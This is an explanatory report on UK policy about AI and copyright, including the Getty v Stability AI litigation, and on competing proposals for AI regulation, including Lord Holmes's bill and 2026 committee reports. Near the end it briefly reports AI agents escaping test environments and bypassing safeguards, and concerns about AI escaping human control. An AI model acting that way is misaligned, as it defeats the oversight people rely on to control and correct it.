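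The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 included a compromise with peers that required ministers to publish a progress update in December 2025. By 19 March 2026 they also had to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, covering technical controls, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. Developers still had no duty to tell an author whether they had used a book.

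### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI was the obvious test of the government's decision to wait for the courts. According to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty sued in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. The High Court gave judgment almost three years later, on 4 November 2025, but *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) did not decide whether training on copyright works without a licence is legal.

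Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that, by the trial, Getty accepted there was no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. Getty therefore dropped its claims about training, as well as those about the pictures the model produced. The main copyright claim left was for secondary infringement, which can apply to a company that imports or deals in an article it has reason to believe is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model was such an article.

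Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's works, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway. She found only limited trade mark infringement, where early versions of the model had produced a small number of images with marks resembling Getty's watermark.

In December 2025 the judge in Getty's case against Stability AI allowed Getty to appeal on copyright. Getty argued that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no copy, Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*. The judge thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A victory there could make it risky to offer some foreign-trained models in Britain,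 but would still leave open whether training in Britain infringes copyright. The judge's order said she had not ruled on Getty's original training claims, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

*German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union publication The Freelance, describes a case that GEMA, a music royalty society, brought against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The Munich regional court ruled on training that had taken place in the United States. It also found that Suno's model contained copies of the songs because people could extract the originals from it, and compared the model to a compressed music file. The article calls this a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling, but the two findings may be compatible, since one model can memorise particular songs while another does not store particular photographs. The German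 ruling does not bind British courts.

So far, events have supported the committee's doubts about relying on litigation. The High Court decided Getty's claim on narrow grounds, and an American lawsuit by authors against Anthropic over pirated books ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. The settlement compensated the authors but did not clarify British law.

The Getty case also exposed the problem of training abroad, which none of the four options would solve alone. Witnesses to the committee's 2026 inquiry said that developers usually collect data and train models outside the UK. A British licensing rule might not apply to that training, and a British exception would help only companies willing to train in the UK. Camrose had told the committee in 2023 that someone intending to infringe copyright could easily train a model in another jurisdiction.

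### Government policy in 2026

The committee published its second report on 6 March 2026, with Baroness Keeley as its new chair and Lord Holmes among its members. This time it took a clear position on opt-outs, asking ministers to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out. It also asked them to make a final decision on AI and copyright within a year and to require developers by law to disclose information about their training data. Lord Holmes's bill had also proposed duties on training data.

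Both sides had forecast large economic effects. Meta cited an estimate by the consultancy Europe Economics and a technology trade association that AI investment in the UK would be $6.4 billion in 2025 with a commercial exception, and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. A study for an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies predicted that generative AI would cost music and audiovisual creators €22 billion by 2028. Each forecast came from an interested party and covered only one side of the question. The committee criticised the investment estimate on these grounds but repeated the revenue forecast without a similar warning.

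Its better evidence came from a government study of the AI sector, in which companies mentioned finance and talent as barriers to growth more often than unclear regulation. Copyright is therefore probably not the main obstacle for British AI companies. The study is less useful for predicting where large foreign developers would train their models.

The committee also argued that technology companies would not be asking for an exception if they thought existing law clearly permitted their training. This is a fair inference about their confidence, but it does not show that they are breaking the law. A company that expects to win in court may still want an exception to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

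Ministers had been retreating from the opt-out since at least September 2025, when they told MPs that they no longer had a preferred option. On 18 March 2026 they laid before Parliament the report and impact assessment that the 2025 Act required, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). In a statement that day, they confirmed that an opt-out was no longer their preferred policy. This was a concession to creators, but it fell short of the committee's request that they rule the option out.

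Ministers had not fully met any of the 2024 recommendations by December 2026. They published options for changing the law several months after the spring 2024 deadline, and the dispute is still unresolved. They have made some progress on datasets with the Creative Content Exchange, a pilot marketplace for licensed material. The committee welcomed the growth of licensing but warned ministers not to rely on a single marketplace.

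Copyright owners still have no legal right to check training data. In August 2026 the government answered a petition by Edward Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they train on. The petition had more than 10,000 signatures, enough to require a reply. The government agreed that greater transparency could help creators assert their rights, but said the March report had found disagreement about what developers should disclose. It promised to consider a legal duty as part of a wider review of how creators can control their work online. That review also covers technical standards, so it could eventually address the committee's recommendation on web crawlers.

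A change of Prime Minister in summer 2026 added to the uncertainty. Baroness Keeley appealed directly to the new leader in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026). When Kanishka Narayan became AI minister in July, with a seat at Cabinet, the trade publication World IP Review reported that the announcement did not mention intellectual property (*No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*). A letter to Narayan shows that his post was split between the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The business department had answered the petition, but Ian Murray, a minister in the culture department, was responsible for the creative industries.

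Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital policy, told the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society in September that the country was "no further forward than we were two years ago" (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026). This fairly describes the law, though she gives ministers little credit for dropping their preference for an opt-out.

On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Murray to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when ministers would publish their review of creators' control and start a consultation on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Ministers had planned to start the consultation in the summer. She requested answers by 30 October, but no reply appears to have been published by early December.

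## Existing regulators or a central AI Authority

The UK's 90 or so regulators differ greatly in size, legal powers and technical knowledge, but ministers expected all of them to apply the same five principles to AI. The Lords committee and Lord Holmes both wanted to keep the existing regulators. The committee asked ministers to strengthen them and the officials who supported them. Lord Holmes also wanted a statutory body to review all the regulators and identify gaps in their work.

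### The regulators' staff and powers

During its 2023 inquiry, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked ten regulators how ready they were to regulate AI. The Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts. The medicines regulator had two data scientists and the equivalent of one and a half people working on AI governance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had nobody in either role, although bias is one of the best-known problems with automated decisions. It also had too little money to take cases to court.

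These figures are a rough guide, because the regulators did not all count in the same way. The Bank of England, for example, reported 82 data scientists, but many worked on monetary policy. Differences in legal powers were probably just as important. Several regulators could not examine an AI system in use or make developers hand over information, and few had the expertise for a technical audit. Penalties also varied, so the same failure might cost a company much more in one sector than in another. The Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that no regulator was directly responsible for some problems with LLMs, such as inaccuracy and bias.

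Ministers were relying on the central functions to deal with this, although regulators still knew little about them in late 2023. DSIT told the committee that the functions had 23 staff, with ten evaluating risk and thirteen handling analysis, co-ordination and delivery for the whole system.

The committee asked DSIT to give these teams more resources and to publish an update on their staffing. It proposed giving the main regulators standard information and audit powers, backed by penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. The central teams would work with regulators on guidance for problems that fell outside any one sector. The committee also wanted the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, to examine who is liable when an LLM causes harm. The plan did not involve a new regulator, and ministers could have hired more officials immediately, but new powers for existing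 regulators would generally have needed legislation.

### The text of the bill

Parliament's text of the 2023 bill has nine short clauses. Clause 1 would have required ministers to create the AI Authority, with eleven functions. Seven of these match the White Paper's central functions. The other four were new:

- ensuring that regulators took account of AI
- looking for gaps in regulators' responsibilities
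- co-ordinating a review of existing laws, such as those on product safety and consumer protection
- accrediting independent AI auditors

The Authority would have had little power of its own. The bill did not allow it to stop a company from releasing a model, withdraw a product, impose a fine or compel a regulator to co-operate. Ministers could also have used regulations to change its functions or dissolve it, after consulting anyone they considered appropriate. Both Houses would have had to approve the regulations, but that is much easier than passing a new Act.

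Clause 2 repeated the White Paper's five principles and added several more, including that businesses should test AI thoroughly and that any burden should be proportionate to its benefits. Lord Holmes described this as putting the principles on a statutory footing. However, only the Authority would have had to "have regard" to them. The duty DSIT was considering would have applied to the regulators, so on this point the government's plan was potentially stronger than the bill.

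Clause 3 required the Authority to work with regulators on "sandboxes", in which companies test new products on a small number of real customers under supervision. Clause 6 required it to run a long-term programme of public engagement. Lord Holmes thought this was probably the most important clause, because people would not trust AI unless they could ask how it affected them.

Clauses 4 and 5 set out the main duties on businesses. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have needed a designated AI officer, responsible for ensuring that it used AI safely, ethically and without bias. It would also have had to let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and an assurance that they had informed consent. Companies selling AI products or services would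 have had to label them. On the copyright dispute, the bill allowed consent to be opt-in or opt-out and left the choice to ministers.

Clause 7 defined AI very broadly, and clause 8 allowed ministers to create offences and fines through regulations. Most of the duties in clauses 4 and 5 also depended on regulations. The exception was a change to the Companies Act 2006 that would have taken effect as soon as the bill became law. Some companies would have had to report their use of AI and their AI officer's name and activities.

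### A recruitment firm under each system

If a recruitment firm with ten staff buys a tool to screen CVs, its legal duties stay the same under the White Paper, because regulators' guidance carries no penalties of its own. If the tool marks down women, a rejected applicant can bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010. But she may never suspect discrimination, because the White Paper's principles don't require anyone to tell her about the tool.

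The firm may be unable to explain the result because it did not build the tool. Even large companies have this problem. Zoë Webster of BT told the committee she was concerned that BT would be held accountable for models when it had "no idea what data it was trained on".

Under the bill, once ministers had made the regulations, the firm would appoint one of its staff as AI officer. The officer would have to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the data the firm used in the tool was unbiased. An accredited auditor could inspect the system, and the supplier would have to give the Authority a record of its training data. These checks would make it more likely that someone discovered the bias before an applicant had to prove it.

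The bill would have done less for the applicant. The labelling duty covered "customers", and a recruitment firm's customers are usually the employers who pay it. Lord Holmes told peers that anyone subject to a service involving AI would see a label, but the text did not clearly guarantee this for job applicants. The bill also gave her no new right to appeal or claim compensation. The Authority might have reported that no regulator properly covered her case, and ministers would then have had to decide what to do.

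### Lord Holmes's case and the objections

Lord Holmes set out his reasons at the second reading on 22 March 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2023), he asked where people could go after an unfair AI decision about a job, a loan or a liver transplant. He said the government had given itself "all the eyes and not the hands", because officials could watch for problems but do little about them.

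He also argued that well-designed regulation encourages investment. He cited a forecast by the accountancy firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but this is not evidence about the effects of regulation. Britain's 2016 sandbox for financial technology was a better example, since more than 50 jurisdictions have copied it. But the Financial Conduct Authority created that sandbox without a central AI body, so its success also supports the government's reliance on existing regulators.

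Viscount Camrose, the minister, had warned that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation. Lord Holmes agreed, but said his bill was not heavy-handed because the AI officer would be a role rather than an extra employee, and the principle of proportionality would prevent excessive burdens. This reply was not fully convincing, because clause 4 applied to "any business", with no exemption for small firms, and the proportionality principle bound only the Authority. The bill defined AI so broadly that a shop might have needed an AI officer because it used a chatbot or even a spam filter. Lord Holmes said he had deliberately made the definition broad and invited peers to debate it. An exemption for small firms with low-risk uses would have solved much of the problem, but peers proposed no amendments.

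Lord Davies of Brixton asked which regulators the bill covered. Lord Holmes said he meant all the economic regulators and any others in sectors where people developed or used AI, and then asked the minister for a complete list of the country's regulators. His request suggests how hard it was to see where the gaps were.

Another concern was that the Authority would duplicate existing work. DSIT already had its central functions, and four of the main digital regulators met in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, as Holmes acknowledged in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation Now*. He told peers that the Authority would not be much bigger in scope than the DSIT unit, which made the proposal look modest but made it harder to explain why it needed an Act. A statutory body could criticise ministers more freely and would be harder to neglect. It could also employ specialists whom small regulators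 could not afford, although the bill did not give it a budget.

Lord Holmes responded to the objection that it was too soon to legislate by asking what ministers would know in a year that they did not know already. This was a fair challenge for recruitment software, since the harms were familiar and equality law already defined discrimination. It was less persuasive for the most advanced models, which have changed a great deal since 2024. The bill left most details to regulations, so ministers could have adapted it to new technology, but passing it would also have postponed many of the difficult decisions.

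### The government's promises of an AI bill

In February 2024, a few days after the committee reported, the Conservative government kept its voluntary approach in DSIT's response to the White Paper consultation. According to Holmes, DSIT identified thirteen regulators that year to set out "strategic approaches" to AI.

Labour seemed more willing to legislate. At the third reading on 10 May 2024, Lord Leong said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" and set up a regulatory innovation office. Labour won the election that July, and in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, it promised to seek legislation on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models".

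Lord Vallance, the science minister, explained the plan on 21 November 2024, when peers debated the committee's report. According to the record in Parallel Parliament, he promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, while existing regulators would continue to deal with everyone else. The AI Safety Institute would become a statutory body, and ministers would consult widely on the bill. Vallance still defended voluntary safety testing as the right model, saying it had encouraged large companies to take part.

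Labour was therefore planning a very different law from Lord Holmes's, though the two could have worked together. Labour's bill would have covered a few developers but not the recruitment firm, whereas Lord Holmes's covered every business that used AI but had no special safety rules for the most powerful models.

Lord Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025, a week after the government had put AI regulation "very firmly on the back burner", according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. Whittaker noted in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that the text had not changed. In November, Lord Holmes was still asking ministers when they would publish their consultation on AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025).

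In a briefing of 3 February 2026, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Lord Holmes complained that principles were still voluntary and that some areas had no competent regulator. He cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that found 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator. This is strong evidence that people want oversight, but not that his particular design would work.

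The next day, regulators told a parliamentary committee that legal powers alone would not be enough. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. The Lords committee had also found in 2023 that regulators lacked resources.

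Lord Holmes's second bill, which Parliament's record lists under the 2024–26 session, lapsed when that session ended in spring 2026. He does not appear to have introduced a third version by early December. The government's own bill had not appeared either, and the King's Speech in May did not mention one.

Lord Holmes instead secured a short debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Young of Acton, a fellow Conservative, warned that more red tape would help large companies with compliance departments and hurt new ones. Lord Markham thought it impossible for one regulator to cover every field. His objection would apply to a regulator that made all the decisions about AI, but the Authority in Lord Holmes's bill would have left most of them to existing bodies. Lord Harper, another Conservative, opposed a single regulator but supported a short law requiring existing ones to adopt a set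 of principles. Such a law would have been close to the duty DSIT considered in 2023, and cheaper than creating an Authority.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" because existing regulators understood the risks in their sectors. In January ministers had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. She also pointed to a planned bill on regulation and growth, which would allow sandboxes across the economy. Ministers had taken up this idea from Lord Holmes. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that successful trials might be used to remove legal protections permanently.

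On 16 July the government said it would legislate where it found gaps, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lord Holmes replied that treating each sector separately would leave gaps in accountability.

### Two parliamentary committees call for legislation

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes both MPs and peers, had begun to examine the same gaps in July 2025. After ten evidence sessions, it published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee found that many regulators dealt with some harms from AI but that no single body co-ordinated them. It also thought the law allowed powerful developers to pass too much responsibility to the organisations that used their products.

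The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator that would set codes of practice, monitor harms and punish wrongdoing (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). High-risk systems would need approval before use, and some uses would be illegal. The regulator could also take systems off the market, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The committee also wanted to ban extremely powerful AI that risked widespread, very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

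These proposals would have helped the job applicant more than Lord Holmes's bill would. Organisations would have to say when they used AI in ways that significantly affected people, and the regulator would be a central place to raise concerns. The tool's supplier would also have duties, depending on its role and the seriousness of the risk. But prior approval could delay useful products, and the regulator would need many more experts than an Authority that mostly co-ordinated others.

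The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on the most advanced models. It opened its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report of 18 November identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of access to models and of powers to stop them, and missing rules on reporting incidents, checking companies' safety claims and protecting whistleblowers. The report suggested that the country might need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, as well as targeted laws and a set of digital rights.

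| | Lord Holmes's bill | Human rights committee | Commons business committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main focus | All businesses that develop, deploy or use AI | The whole supply chain, according to risk | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Before release | Records of training data, but no approval | Approval for high-risk systems | Access to models and evidence of safety |
| Stopping a system | No power in the text | Power to take it off the market | Powers to restrict or halt its use |
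| Enforcement | Offences and fines left to regulations | A regulator able to impose sanctions | Better rules on liability and redress |

Both committees went further than Lord Holmes on the power to stop dangerous systems, a power the Lords committee had also wanted in 2024. They wanted legislation for different reasons. The human rights committee was mainly concerned with people who were already losing jobs, privacy or legal protection, while the Commons committee was responding to AI agents that had escaped from test environments and bypassed safeguards. A regulator suited to checking recruitment tools might not have the skills to test a frontier model, so a single body might need two quite different groups of staff.

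The government has not accepted the case for a central regulator. In a letter to the Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers had until 14 November to answer the human rights committee but had still not done so when campaigners wrote to the Prime Minister, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December. The government's reply to the Commons committee is due in January 2027 under the usual two-month timetable.
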